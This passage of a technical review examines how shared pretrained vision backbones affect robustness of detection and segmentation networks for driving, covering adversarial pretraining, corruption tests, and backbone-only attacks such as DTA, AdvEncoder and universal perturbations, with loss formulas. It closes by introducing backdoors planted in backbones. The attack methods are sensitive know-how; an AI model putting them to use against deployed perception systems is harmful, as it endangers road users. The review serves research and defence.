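Croce and colleagues made nearly the same change for segmentation and called it PIR-AT, short for adversarial training from pretrained robust ImageNet models. Their main experiment isolates the backbone's effect better than the main detector comparison does. They trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone twice on PASCAL VOC, starting once from an ordinary backbone and once from an adversarially pretrained one. Both runs trained against the same attack for the same number of epochs (passes through the training images), and both started with random decoder weights.

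They trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and then tested with SEA, their ensemble of attacks. At 8/255, twice the training budget, the network with the robust start labelled 71.7 percent of pixels correctly, against 65.3 percent for the ordinary start. Their mIoU scores were 34.6 and 28.2 percent, respectively. Even the better network therefore lost more than half of its clean mIoU of 75.2 percent, which pixel accuracy alone does not show.

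The gap depends heavily on how much adversarial training follows. In the table below, "rounds" means rounds of the PGD attack used in training, and scores are in percent.

| Starting backbone | Rounds | Epochs | Clean mIoU | Pixel accuracy at 8/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially pretrained | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 44.1 | 16.6 |
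| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 65.3 | 28.2 |
| Adversarially pretrained | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 35.1 |

With two rounds and 50 epochs of training, the backbone determined whether the network had any robustness. With five rounds and 300 epochs, a network starting from the ordinary backbone caught up. In this experiment, the backbone therefore affected how quickly the network became robust much more than how robust it could eventually get. For a developer with a limited budget, that difference in speed may matter just as much, because six times as many epochs require a lot of extra computation.

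This is in slight tension with the detector results, where an ordinary backbone remained far behind even after ten times the usual training. The experiments differ in task, backbone and type of adversarial training. Li and colleagues used a variant that takes less compute because it uses each gradient to update both the image and the weights, and it may be less effective when training starts from a non-robust backbone. They compared it with full ten-round PGD training only on the robust backbone, where PGD scored almost the same (32.4 percent instead of 32.2).

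The advantage of a robust backbone held in every matched comparison by Croce and colleagues. With a larger ConvNeXt, mIoU on VOC at 8/255 rose from 30.5 to 36.4 percent. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes and is much harder, mIoU at 4/255 rose from 12.8 to 17.2 percent for UPerNet and from 11.1 to 14.9 percent for Segmenter, which uses a plain vision transformer as its backbone. The ADE20K scores are still very low, and at 8/255 both networks score only about 5 percent, so a robust backbone makes a segmentation network harder to attack but not dependable.

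Li and colleagues also applied their training method to panoptic segmentation. Their network scored a panoptic quality of 20.6 percent under attack, compared with 15.9 percent for an earlier defence tested with a weaker attack. The two networks were trained differently, so this result is supporting evidence rather than another controlled comparison of backbones.

### Noise, blur and simulated weather

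A backbone can also pass on resistance to ordinary image damage. Yamada and Otani tested this in 2022 with four backbones of similar size. One was a ResNet-50 with ordinary pretraining. Two were ResNet-50s pretrained with deliberately damaged images, one using ANT and the other combining DeepAugment and AugMix. The fourth was Swin-T, the smallest Swin transformer, pretrained without damaged images.

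They froze each backbone, trained a Mask R-CNN detector on COCO and a UPerNet segmentation network on ADE20K, and applied fifteen simulated corruptions to the test images. The table gives the percentage of clean accuracy lost, with detection before the slash and segmentation after it. "Digital" covers changes such as JPEG compression and low contrast.

| Frozen backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
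|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 36.1 / 49.0 | 44.0 / 29.4 | 21.2 / 17.0 | 17.6 / 25.7 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 / 17.8 | 39.3 / 23.4 | 17.7 / 13.0 | 16.2 / 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 / 20.1 | 29.3 / 19.5 | 15.5 / 13.0 | 11.3 / 19.1 |
| Swin-T, ordinary | 18.0 / 13.6 | 38.2 / 23.5 | 17.9 / 16.4 | 10.1 / 14.3 |

Few experiments use the same backbones in both a detector and a segmentation network, so this one is closely relevant to shared weaknesses. The ordinary ResNet-50 came last in all eight comparisons. The three ResNets differ only in pretraining, so a weakness left over from pretraining appeared in both tasks, and better pretraining reduced it in both.

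ANT's protection is quite specific, however. It cut the segmentation network's performance loss under noise from 49.0 to 17.8 percent but barely reduced the loss in simulated weather. Swin-T lost the least on both tasks in simulated weather, the condition a driving system would encounter most often.

Developers more often fine-tune the whole network, so Yamada and Otani repeated the experiment that way. The two specially pretrained ResNets still lost less accuracy than the ordinary one. But Swin-T now had the smallest average loss on both detection and segmentation, even though the ResNet with DeepAugment and AugMix had been the most robust of the four on ImageNet. Yamada and Otani interpret this to mean that fine-tuning can erase what a network has stored in its weights, while the benefits of its architecture remain.

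This is plausible, but they compared only two architectures, as they acknowledge. They also trained the Swin networks with settings from Swin's developers and the ResNets with other defaults, so the architecture wasn't the only difference. Pretraining mattered for Swin as well. Swin-Base was less robust than the smaller Swin-Small when both were pretrained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. After pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet, Swin-Base was generally more robust than Swin-Small.

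They also tested the learning rate, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on images damaged by another method. Slower fine-tuning preserved more of the network's robustness, so it lost a smaller share of its accuracy on corrupted images. But its accuracy on clean images was lower, because it had learned less of the new task in the time available. In the detector experiments, slowing the backbone's training improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but a developer can't count on getting both improvements.

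### Two studies that seem to disagree about adversarial pretraining

Yamada and Otani also tested adversarially trained backbones and concluded that they do not transfer robustness to detection and segmentation, but Li and colleagues call the same kind of backbone essential. Both groups took their adversarially trained ResNet-50s from the same earlier project.

Differences in what each group measured explain most of the disagreement. Yamada and Otani tested their finished networks on noise, blur, fog and the other corruptions, but not on adversarial attacks. Adversarial pretraining prepares a network for tiny, carefully chosen changes to its input pixels, and there is no strong reason to expect this to help much with fog.

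The fine-tuning also differed. Li and colleagues continued adversarial training on the detection images, while Yamada and Otani fine-tuned all the weights without adversarial training. The experiments by Nern and colleagues showed that this kind of full fine-tuning can remove most of a backbone's resistance to attacks. An attack on Yamada and Otani's networks might therefore have succeeded easily, which would not contradict the results for detectors.

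Their measurements also support a less negative conclusion than the one they drew. They used four backbones, adversarially trained with increasingly large perturbations. The one trained on the smallest perturbations did best on corrupted ImageNet images, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its accuracy on both COCO and ADE20K. The other three started from lower clean accuracy, so their smaller percentage losses need not mean better detection in fog. Robustness to corruptions on ImageNet seems to have predicted the ranking on the new tasks badly. This experiment leaves unclear whether adversarial pretraining helps or hurts in bad weather.

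### Eight backbones that fail to a similar degree

The 2025 paper *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* is a more serious challenge to the idea that backbones matter. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared eight ResNet-50 backbones, seven trained on unlabelled images by different self-supervised methods and one trained on ImageNet labels. They froze each backbone, trained the same kind of head on it for each task and attacked the resulting model. The table gives the range across the eight backbones, in percent.

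| Task | Clean score | Score under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ImageNet | 68.9–76.1 | 32.1–40.5 | 46–57 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 74.2–77.9 | 16.5–20.5 | 73–78 |
| Detection, INRIA Person | 86.1–88.4 | 13.1–22.0 | 75–85 |

Self-supervised backbones were generally somewhat more robust than the supervised one in ImageNet classification, but in segmentation all eight backbones lost about three quarters of their accuracy under attack. Çağatan and colleagues infer that the attacks mainly hit the segmentation module, and that task-specific parts may override any robustness the backbone has.

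The evidence doesn't really support blaming the head. None of the eight backbones had any adversarial training, and all have the same architecture. If all of them are fragile, every network built on them will fail, whatever its head. Testing whether the head is to blame requires comparing different heads, and the study used only one type for each task. When Li and colleagues changed the head, scores under the attack on the class barely changed.

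The attacks also differed between tasks, so the larger losses in segmentation and detection don't show that these tasks weaken a backbone. For segmentation, the researchers used seven attacks, from a single gradient step to PGD and DAG. The undefended networks still scored 16 to 21 percent mIoU under attack, which is surprisingly high because stronger attacks bring such networks close to zero. The weaker attacks may explain these high scores.

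Their own results on COCO suggest the opposite. With frozen backbones, the share of detection accuracy lost ranged from 50 percent for the best self-supervised method to 67 percent for the supervised backbone. Only the pretraining differed, and the spread was wider than on ImageNet.

Another of their findings matters more for shared backbones, though it comes from classification. They distinguished attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image from *universal perturbations*, single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. They then tested whether the backbones most vulnerable on ImageNet were also the most vulnerable on other collections of photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order was identical.

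With frozen backbones, the correlation was 0.79 for per-image attacks and 0.83 for universal ones. After full fine-tuning, it fell to 0.12 for per-image attacks but stayed high, at 0.88, for universal ones. Fine-tuning thus seems to reshuffle vulnerability to per-image attacks but not to universal ones. With only eight backbones, the exact values are uncertain, but the difference is large. Universal perturbations are the more practical threat to a car, because the attacker doesn't have to recompute them for every frame.

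Results from Çağatan and colleagues also complicate the claim that architecture is what matters, because whether a vision transformer is safer than a ResNet seems to depend on how it was trained. They compared the two architectures under two of the self-supervised methods. With DINO (the pretraining method that preceded DINOv2, not the detector), a ResNet-50 lost 55 percent of its ImageNet accuracy under attack, while a larger transformer lost 42 percent. With MoCoV3, the ResNet-50 did better, losing 46 percent while a transformer of similar size lost 61 percent.

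### What wide comparisons of published models add

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, largely as their developers released them. This gives far more variety than any controlled experiment, but the models differ in age, size, training data and head as well as in backbone. The benchmark can therefore reveal patterns associated with a type of backbone, but it usually can't establish that the backbone causes them.

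The benchmark's segmentation results reveal little, because nearly every model fails completely when an attack runs for 20 rounds and can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The models held up slightly better when the limit applied to the perturbation's overall length instead, and those with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust. Detectors with transformer backbones did only marginally better under attack than those with convolutional backbones. The benchmark used general-purpose attacks on the detectors, so attacks designed for detection might show a larger difference.

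The pattern is clearer for corruptions. Both segmentation models and detectors lost less accuracy with transformer backbones than with convolutional ones, which agrees with Yamada and Otani. However, detectors with ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional backbone, did about as well as those with transformers. ConvNeXt-T, a smaller version, was also the better of the two backbones in the adversarial experiments on COCO. The advantage may therefore come from newer designs and training methods in general rather than from attention itself.

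Some detectors in the benchmark appear with several backbones, so comparing their results comes closer to isolating the backbone's effect. DINO and DDQ-DETR, both descendants of DETR, did relatively well under corruptions with a large Swin backbone and very poorly with ResNet-50. But the large Swin has several times as many parameters, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of design. Across all the models, parameter count was only moderately related to robustness. Mask2Former was more robust to attack than InternImage, a segmentation model with far more parameters.

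*SemSegBench & DetecBench* also found no correlation, among detectors, between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. This is a good reason to treat the results of Li and colleagues and those of Yamada and Otani as measurements of different things. A developer who chooses a backbone for its performance in fog learns little about its resistance to attacks.

### Road scenes in these experiments

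The controlled experiments that swapped in specially pretrained backbones all used general photographs. Li and colleagues used PASCAL VOC and COCO, Croce and colleagues used PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, and Yamada and Otani used COCO and ADE20K. These datasets include many cars and pedestrians, but few of their images resemble the view from a car's forward camera, which shows many small, distant objects in every frame. Detectors also remained weak on small objects when given a better backbone. On COCO, the robust ConvNeXt-T raised the strict mAP of Faster R-CNN under attack from 22.2 to 28.7 percent on large objects, but only from 5.6 to 7.4 percent on small ones.

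Çağatan and colleagues tested segmentation networks with frozen backbones on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. Under attack, the networks lost 74 to 84 percent of their accuracy across the two datasets, so ordinary ResNet-50 backbones offered no more protection on street scenes than on other images.

The segmentation half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers Cityscapes and ACDC, a collection of street scenes recorded at night and in real fog, rain and snow. Models trained on Cityscapes that did well on average under simulated corruptions also tended to do well on ACDC. This makes it more likely that the ranking of backbones in simulated weather is informative about their performance on real roads, at least for segmentation. The detection half includes no road dataset and no images of real bad weather.

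For attacks, no comparable study has checked whether the gain from an adversarially pretrained backbone carries over to road images. The gain could well differ in size there, since Nern and colleagues found that a backbone's stability depends on the images it processes. Researchers would need few new resources to test this, because the robust backbones are public and Cityscapes has labels for training both a detector and a segmentation network.

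## Attacks made from the public backbone alone

An attacker who wants to disrupt a car's perception probably can't get the weights of its detector, but may be able to download the pretrained backbone its developer started from. In a *backbone attack*, the attacker uses that public backbone to compute a perturbation and adds it to an image the finished network will process. The attacker doesn't need to know which heads the developer added or how they were trained. This works very well when the developer left the backbone frozen. After full fine-tuning, published results range from near-total success to near-total failure, probably in large part because studies differ in the size of the perturbation and in how much fine-tuning changed the backbone.

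### Pushing the features away from their clean values

An ordinary attack raises the loss of a particular head. Without a head, the attacker can still measure how far the backbone's features have moved. Let b(x) be the features of the clean image. The usual backbone attack solves

minimise cos(b(x + δ), b(x)) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here cos is the *cosine similarity* of two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The attacker runs PGD on this quantity and needs no labels. When δ is zero, the similarity is at its maximum and its slope is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The attack therefore starts from a small random change to the image.

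As in the earlier example with a hundred pixels, the attacker assumes that any head will make errors if the features change enough. The attack can fail if the features change in a direction that doesn't affect the head's output.

Pulfer and colleagues found that the plain cosine can also mislead the attacker, because some backbones' features have an average far from zero. Suppose a backbone computes two features, and their average over many images is (10, 0). A clean image has features (10, 1), and the attack changes them to (10, −1). The second feature, the only one that varies between images, has changed sign, but the cosine similarity is still 0.98. If the attacker first subtracts the average, the features become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity is −1. Subtracting the average made the attack slightly stronger on all four backbones they tested. On one, accuracy under attack fell from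 9.2 to 6.2 percent.

### How far attacks travel without a shared backbone

Some attacks cross between networks that have no backbone in common, and these set the baseline for judging a backbone attack.

In 2017, Xie and colleagues tested their DAG perturbations on three increasingly difficult targets: a network with the same architecture but different training data, one with a different architecture for the same task, and one for a different task. Transfer was clearly strongest between networks with the same architecture. Adding together perturbations from different networks made them more likely to work on an unfamiliar one. The attack still required the full source network, including its head, rather than the backbone alone.

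Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, dropped the head. Their attack takes an ordinary image classifier and lowers the standard deviation of the values in one of its middle feature maps. They compare this to turning down the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it disappear. They also give a short argument for why it should work on any task. Suppose a later layer computes a score y as a weighted sum of the features a, with weights w. A small step that reduces the spread of a changes the score by an amount proportional to

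−Cov(w, a) / Std(a).

If the score is high because the weights align with the features, the covariance is positive and the score falls. The argument applies whether y is "pedestrian" in a detector or "road" in a segmentation network. It holds only for small steps and a single linear layer, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack left detectors with a 52 percent lower mAP, and segmentation networks with a 31 percent lower mIoU, than the best earlier attack in the comparison did. The perturbations came from the classifiers VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. The targets included detectors built on ResNet-50, MobileNet and DarkNet, and segmentation networks built on ResNet-101. The attack also degraded four of Google's commercial image-recognition services, whose networks the attackers couldn't see.

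The same comparison included weaker attacks. Plain PGD on the VGG-16 classifier, run for 100 rounds, left a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone at 4.9 percent mAP on COCO and YOLOv3 at 21.6 percent, although neither detector contains VGG-16. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual limit. At that strength, an attacker evidently doesn't need the detector's own backbone to do serious damage, so any added risk from sharing a backbone has to appear at smaller budgets.

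### One perturbation, two heads

Pulfer and colleagues ran the most direct test. They froze DINOv2, trained one simple head to classify PASCAL VOC photographs and another to segment them, and attacked the backbone without using either head. They held the overall noise at 40 decibels, a typical pixel change of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

A vision transformer like DINOv2 outputs a list of features for each patch of the image and another, the *class token*, that summarises the whole image. The attacker can target either the patch features or the class token. The table compares both attacks with ordinary ones, in which the attacker knows one of the heads. ViT-S and ViT-B are the two smallest sizes of DINOv2, and scores are in percent.

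| Attack | ViT-S: accuracy | ViT-S: mIoU | ViT-B: accuracy | ViT-B: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Backbone, patch features | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Backbone, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

Attacking the patch features ruined both tasks at once. To compare this with an attacker who knows the head, they define *relative efficiency* as

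η = 100 × (score under backbone attack − clean score) / (score under head-specific attack − clean score).

For segmentation with ViT-S, the relative efficiency is 100 × (11.6 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or 97 percent, so knowing the head would have helped the attacker very little. With ViT-B it is 102 percent, meaning the backbone attack did slightly more damage than the attack designed for segmentation. That can only happen if the designed attack was not the best possible one, which fits the earlier finding that simple attacks on segmentation waste effort on pixels that are already wrong. Relative efficiency therefore slightly overstates how close the backbone attack comes to the best possible attack. The raw scores don't have this problem, and they still show a large drop, from 81.4 to 11.6 with ViT-S.

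Ordinary image damage had a far smaller effect. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the ViT-S classifier's accuracy from 96.3 to 95.8 percent and its mIoU from 81.4 to 81.2. A developer who tested only for such damage would have thought the system very reliable.

The same method also worked against systems that use a public backbone for other tasks. It cut the score of an image-search system built on the smallest DINOv2 from 82.1 to 0.6 percent. Attacking only the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, lowered its score on open-ended questions from 76.9 to 41.6 percent.

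These systems used simple heads and everyday photographs, and none of them was a detector. But an attacker using only the shared backbone made two outputs fail together with one perturbation. This is about the closest evidence there is for the basic claim about shared backbones.

### Do attacks on segmentation transfer badly?

An attack designed for the segmentation head lowered the ViT-S classifier's accuracy to 40.6 percent, while an attack designed for the classifier lowered segmentation mIoU to 19.8 percent. On the relative scale, the segmentation attack had 58 percent of the possible effect on classification, and the classification attack had 85 percent of the possible effect on segmentation. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that head-specific attacks transfer to other tasks only to a limited extent, but this limit appears to apply mainly to attacks designed for segmentation.

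The paper's example images partly explain this. Attacks on the classifier usually left the outlines of objects nearly intact in the segmentation output but gave the whole object the wrong class, which greatly lowers mIoU. Attacks on segmentation did not change the classifier's prediction in three of six examples. A classifier can still recognise a bus from the features that remain when most pixels are mislabelled.

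Sobh and colleagues found the opposite in a driving network, where damage passed from segmentation to detection but hardly the other way. The two studies differ in the second task, the backbone and its training. Poor transfer is therefore not a general property of segmentation attacks, and some of it may come from using a weak attack. Xie and colleagues, whose attack ignores pixels that are already misclassified, found some transfer between segmentation and detection.

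An attacker who wants both object detection and semantic segmentation to fail in a car can target the shared backbone's features instead of the task heads.

### Detectors and segmentation networks after fine-tuning

Most developers change the backbone when they build a detector, so the public copy no longer matches. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, designed an attack (DTA) for this situation. They compute the cosine similarity separately for each token and then average:

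loss at layer k = (1/T) · sum over tokens t of cos(b_k(x + δ)_t, b_k(x)_t),

where T is the number of tokens and b_k(x)_t is what layer k outputs for token t. For a common size of transformer, joining all the tokens would make one list of 151,296 numbers, and in so many dimensions the cosine tends to come out nearly the same for different images. Averaging over lists of 768 avoids this.

The attack also searches for the best layers to target, starting with three rounds on the first layer. If the average similarity there falls below 0.25, it stops. Otherwise it attacks all the layers from a third of the way up, finds the four whose similarity dropped most, and starts again on those alone. The lower the similarity fell on the public backbone, the more often the fine-tuned network failed.

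Which layers were weakest depended on the pretraining. In a transformer trained by MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, they were layers 1 to 3 of 12. They were layers 7 to 9 in one trained by DINO and the last two in one trained on labelled images. But on frozen DINOv2, Pulfer and colleagues found that the final layer was the best target and the middle layers were the worst. When they attacked the patch features at layer 5, the classifier was still 72.6 percent accurate. The heads take the final layer's output directly, so that layer is the natural target as long as the developer hasn't changed the backbone.

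Zheng and colleagues tested DTA on ViTDet, a detector, and UPerNet, a segmentation model. Their developers had fine-tuned both models from a ViT-B pretrained with MAE. NRDM, an older attack, distorts the features of one fixed layer. PAP, also older, uses a single perturbation for every image.

| Attack | ViTDet: mAP on COCO | UPerNet: mIoU on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 48.1 |
| NRDM | 45.8 | 24.0 |
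| PAP | 35.7 | 17.5 |
| DTA | 35.6 | 15.5 |

The detector lost 31 percent of its score and the segmentation network 68 percent. This doesn't show that detectors are safer, because the attack on the detector changed only a region of 448 by 448 pixels in the upper-left corner of the image, leaving objects elsewhere mostly undisturbed. For segmentation, the region was 512 by 512. The detector's AP50 fell from 72.1 to 53.9 percent, so it missed or misclassified many objects rather than only drawing inaccurate boxes.

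Both networks remained vulnerable to attacks computed from the original backbone, even though they had been fine-tuned separately. But they were tested on different photographs, so the experiment did not test whether one altered image would fool both.

Zheng and colleagues also report no comparison with a detector built on a backbone unrelated to the MAE transformer, which might have lost some of those 16 points too. Their perturbation budget of 10/255 was not far below the 16/255 at which attacks transferred easily between unrelated networks.

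### How much protection fine-tuning gives

Developers who find full fine-tuning too expensive often use *LoRA*, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small corrections to some of them. A weight table in ViT-B's attention layers has 768 by 768 entries, or 589,824. A rank-8 LoRA correction to that table is the product of two narrow tables with 12,288 entries in total, about 2 percent as many.

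Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers on ImageNet in both ways and attacked them with perturbations computed on the original public models. The table gives the percentage classification accuracy under the backbone attack on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
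| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Full fine-tuning protected the networks almost completely, while LoRA gave almost no protection. Under attack, the fully fine-tuned networks scored about as well as or better than the networks with frozen backbones did on clean images.

DTA's results contradict this, showing almost no benefit from full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues report that fully fine-tuned networks misclassified 93.1 percent of attacked images, averaged over ten image datasets and three kinds of pretraining. The figure was 95.2 percent with LoRA and 95.3 percent with AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the existing layers.

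Part of the gap arises because DTA's success rate counts every test image the network gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. That can't explain a difference of 80 points. The size of the perturbation probably explains more, since DTA can change each colour value by up to 10 steps, almost four times the typical change at 40 decibels. Zheng's networks may also have stayed closer to the public weights, because they were trained on much smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, while Pulfer's were trained on all of ImageNet. Finally, DTA searches for layers that transfer well, which the other attack doesn't.

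Some models were more resistant to DTA than the average. With the DINO backbone on photographs of house numbers, DTA caused errors on 37.1 percent of images after full fine-tuning, compared with 78.0 percent after LoRA. DTA was also less effective on larger transformers, with the average error rate across four datasets falling from 93.1 percent for the small version to 75.3 percent for the large one.

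Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested many more combinations. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, varying the training images, the number of new layers and whether the backbone stayed frozen. They then attacked each classifier with perturbations computed on other classifiers built from the same backbone, for about 20,000 comparisons in total. These other classifiers represent an attacker's guesses about how the developer trained the target.

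Knowing whether the developer had fine-tuned the whole network or only the new layers helped the attacker most. Knowing the training images came second, and knowing the number of new layers hardly helped. Attacks computed on stand-in models worked much less well against fully fine-tuned targets, regardless of what else the attacker had guessed correctly. Attacks computed on the backbone alone worked better than nearly all of the stand-in attacks, and the researchers describe them as highly effective however the developer had trained the target.

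They also tested how useful the backbone's weights are to an attacker. For one ResNet-50, they compared an attacker who had only the public backbone with one who knew every detail of the developer's training and had repeated it with a different batch size. The attacker with only the backbone did at least as well on average. Keeping the training details secret therefore offers little protection if the backbone is public.

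Their claim that backbone attacks beat strong attacks on unknown models is weaker. The rival attack relies on information gained by sending altered images to the target, and they limited it to 10 tries per image. They note that such attacks normally use 1,000 to 100,000.

Together, these studies support fairly firmly the conclusion that frozen and lightly tuned backbones are easy to attack. Against fully tuned ones, a small perturbation can fail where a larger one succeeds. Running DTA at 40 decibels against Pulfer's fully tuned networks would show how much of the dispute is explained by differences in perturbation budget.

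### One pattern for every image

On a moving car, an attack like DTA would have to compute a new perturbation for every frame. Universal perturbations avoid this.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, built an attack of this kind called AdvEncoder. They train a small network to generate the pattern δ by minimising

loss = s − 5 · ‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖ + ‖δ‖.

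The term s is large when the altered image's features resemble those of the clean image more than those of other images. The filter H keeps only fine texture, so the middle term rewards changes to texture, which neural networks rely on heavily. The last term keeps the pattern faint. A second version makes a visible patch that covers 3 percent of the image and can look like anything.

In one test, they took small ResNet-18 backbones pretrained on ImageNet by 14 methods, froze them, and trained a classifier on each to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The classifiers were right on 88 to 96 percent of clean images. They computed the attacks without the developer's data or anything resembling it, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Depending on the backbone, the faint pattern succeeded on 64 to 82 percent of images and the patch on 91 to 99 percent.

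Recognising a sign in a cropped image is much easier than finding one in a street scene. The images were also only 64 by 64 pixels, so the patch was about 11 by 11. The researchers pasted it in digitally.

AdvEncoder also worked on Mask R-CNN, a detector that outlines each object as well as boxing it, which its developer had fine-tuned on COCO from a public ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues report damage to both the boxes and the outlines. Mask R-CNN draws its outlines inside the boxes it has found, so an attack that removes a box also removes the outline. The result is therefore weak evidence that both functions failed through the shared backbone. A semantic segmentation head that works independently of the boxes would be a fairer test.

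In the ViTDet table, PAP's single pattern reduced the detector to 35.7 percent, about the same as DTA's separate perturbation for each image. This suggests that universal patterns can be very strong, though the detector's MAE backbone probably made the attack easier. Against fully tuned classifiers, PAP caused errors on 94.7 percent of images when the backbone was pretrained with MAE, 34.4 percent when it was pretrained on labels, and 23.0 percent when it was pretrained with DINO. The segmentation network also used MAE, so the table only shows PAP against the most vulnerable of these three backbones.

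Results from Çağatan and colleagues suggest that universal patterns may also survive fine-tuning better. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that AdvEncoder was still effective after they fine-tuned a whole backbone, but they used only a small amount of data, and a carmaker would probably use far more.

### When the attacker has the wrong backbone

An attacker may not know which backbone a developer used. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on each of 18 public transformers and tried them on all the others. At 40 decibels, the attacks seldom worked. They transferred somewhat more often between two sizes of the same model, but still unreliably.

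Stronger perturbations changed this. At 32 decibels, where pixel values typically change by about 6.4 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attacks used one transformer, iBOT, as the source and three others as targets. The table gives classification accuracy under attack, in percent. The SIA attack varies the image in each round so that the perturbation doesn't depend too closely on one network.

| Backbone attack | iBOT (source) | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
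|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| SIA | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

Plain PGD made the classifier on the source backbone fail but had little effect on the one on DINOv2. SIA cut accuracy on DINOv2 by more than half. Transfer between backbones therefore depends partly on the attack method, and the weak transfer at 40 decibels reflects the use of PGD as well as the networks themselves.

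Detectors show a similar pattern. In the transfer tests by Li and colleagues, the attack was more effective when the source and target detectors shared a backbone, even though the attacker had also used the source detector's head.

Sharing a backbone seems to make attacks easier. An attacker with the right backbone can succeed with a faint perturbation and a simple method, but otherwise needs a more visible change, a better method, or both. Using different backbones for detection and segmentation would make attacks harder, but the extra protection may be small at a perturbation size of 16/255.

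### Starting from a robust backbone

Attacks made from the public backbone are less effective when that backbone has been adversarially pretrained. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that another group had adversarially pretrained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. DTA caused errors on fewer than 30 percent of images after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45 percent after LoRA, compared with more than 90 percent for ordinary backbones. The LoRA version did almost 10 points worse under attack than the fully tuned one, although the two were about equally accurate on clean images. The fine-tuning involved no further adversarial training, so some of the protection survived ordinary fine-tuning, at least against an attacker who has only the public weights.

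Zhou and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they tested AdvEncoder on an adversarially trained backbone. The training made the faint pattern slightly less effective, but a stronger pattern still got through, and the patch worked as well as before. This kind of training prepares a network for small changes spread over the whole image, whereas a patch is a large change in one place.

Developers can also train a network on the attack's examples. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on DTA examples from CIFAR-10, it kept 87.8 percent accuracy against DTA, while a network trained on PAP's examples kept only 26.3 percent. The DTA-trained network scored 90.5 percent on clean images, about seven points below the PAP-trained one. The researchers tested both networks only against perturbations made from the public backbone. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could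 do better.

### What carries over to a car

Research driving systems often keep their pretrained backbones frozen or nearly unchanged, which can leave them open to these attacks. *BADAS-3.0* and *The Constant Eye* both use frozen backbones, as do several of the bird's-eye-view systems built on DINOv2. If the frozen weights are public, an attacker can compute exactly the features that the car's heads will receive. *Foundation4D* fine-tunes its image encoder so slowly that anyone with the starting weights would probably have a close copy of the finished ones.

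The risk to production cars is harder to judge. A carmaker can fine-tune the whole network on a large private collection of road images, which would make it more like the fully tuned networks that resisted Pulfer's attack. The maker may also shrink the network or train a new one to imitate a larger model, and none of these experiments tests how well a backbone attack works after either change. An outsider would first have to find out which backbone the maker started from. If it was public and the fine-tuning was light, the attacks described here would be relevant.

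The images also weaken the comparison, because these tests ran the detectors and segmentation networks on COCO, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, and the only road data were cropped traffic signs. Attacks could reduce detection of distant pedestrians by more than the average, since detectors in the white-box tests lost the largest share of their accuracy on small objects.

An attacker also needs a way to get the perturbation into the image. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbation doesn't survive resizing or flipping, and a car's software may crop and resize each frame before the backbone receives it. The attacker would have to either allow for the resizing when computing the perturbation or alter the frame afterwards, which requires access to the car's computer. A printed patch doesn't require that access, but it has to work through the camera, which experiments on commercial cars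 have shown to be difficult.

The Cityscapes test described earlier, which puts both heads on one backbone, would also work for backbone attacks. Researchers would compute one perturbation from the backbone alone, count the pedestrians that both heads miss, and subtract those that a detector with an unrelated backbone also misses.

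## Backdoors and biases inherited from pretrained models

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a backbone before the driving developer downloads it, so that a simple trigger, such as a sticker, causes an error. A backbone can pass on unintended flaws too, such as a false association learned from unbalanced pretraining images. Both kinds of flaw easily survive when developers freeze the backbone, and some survive even when they retrain every layer. Most of the evidence comes from image classification.

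### How a trigger outlasts fine-tuning

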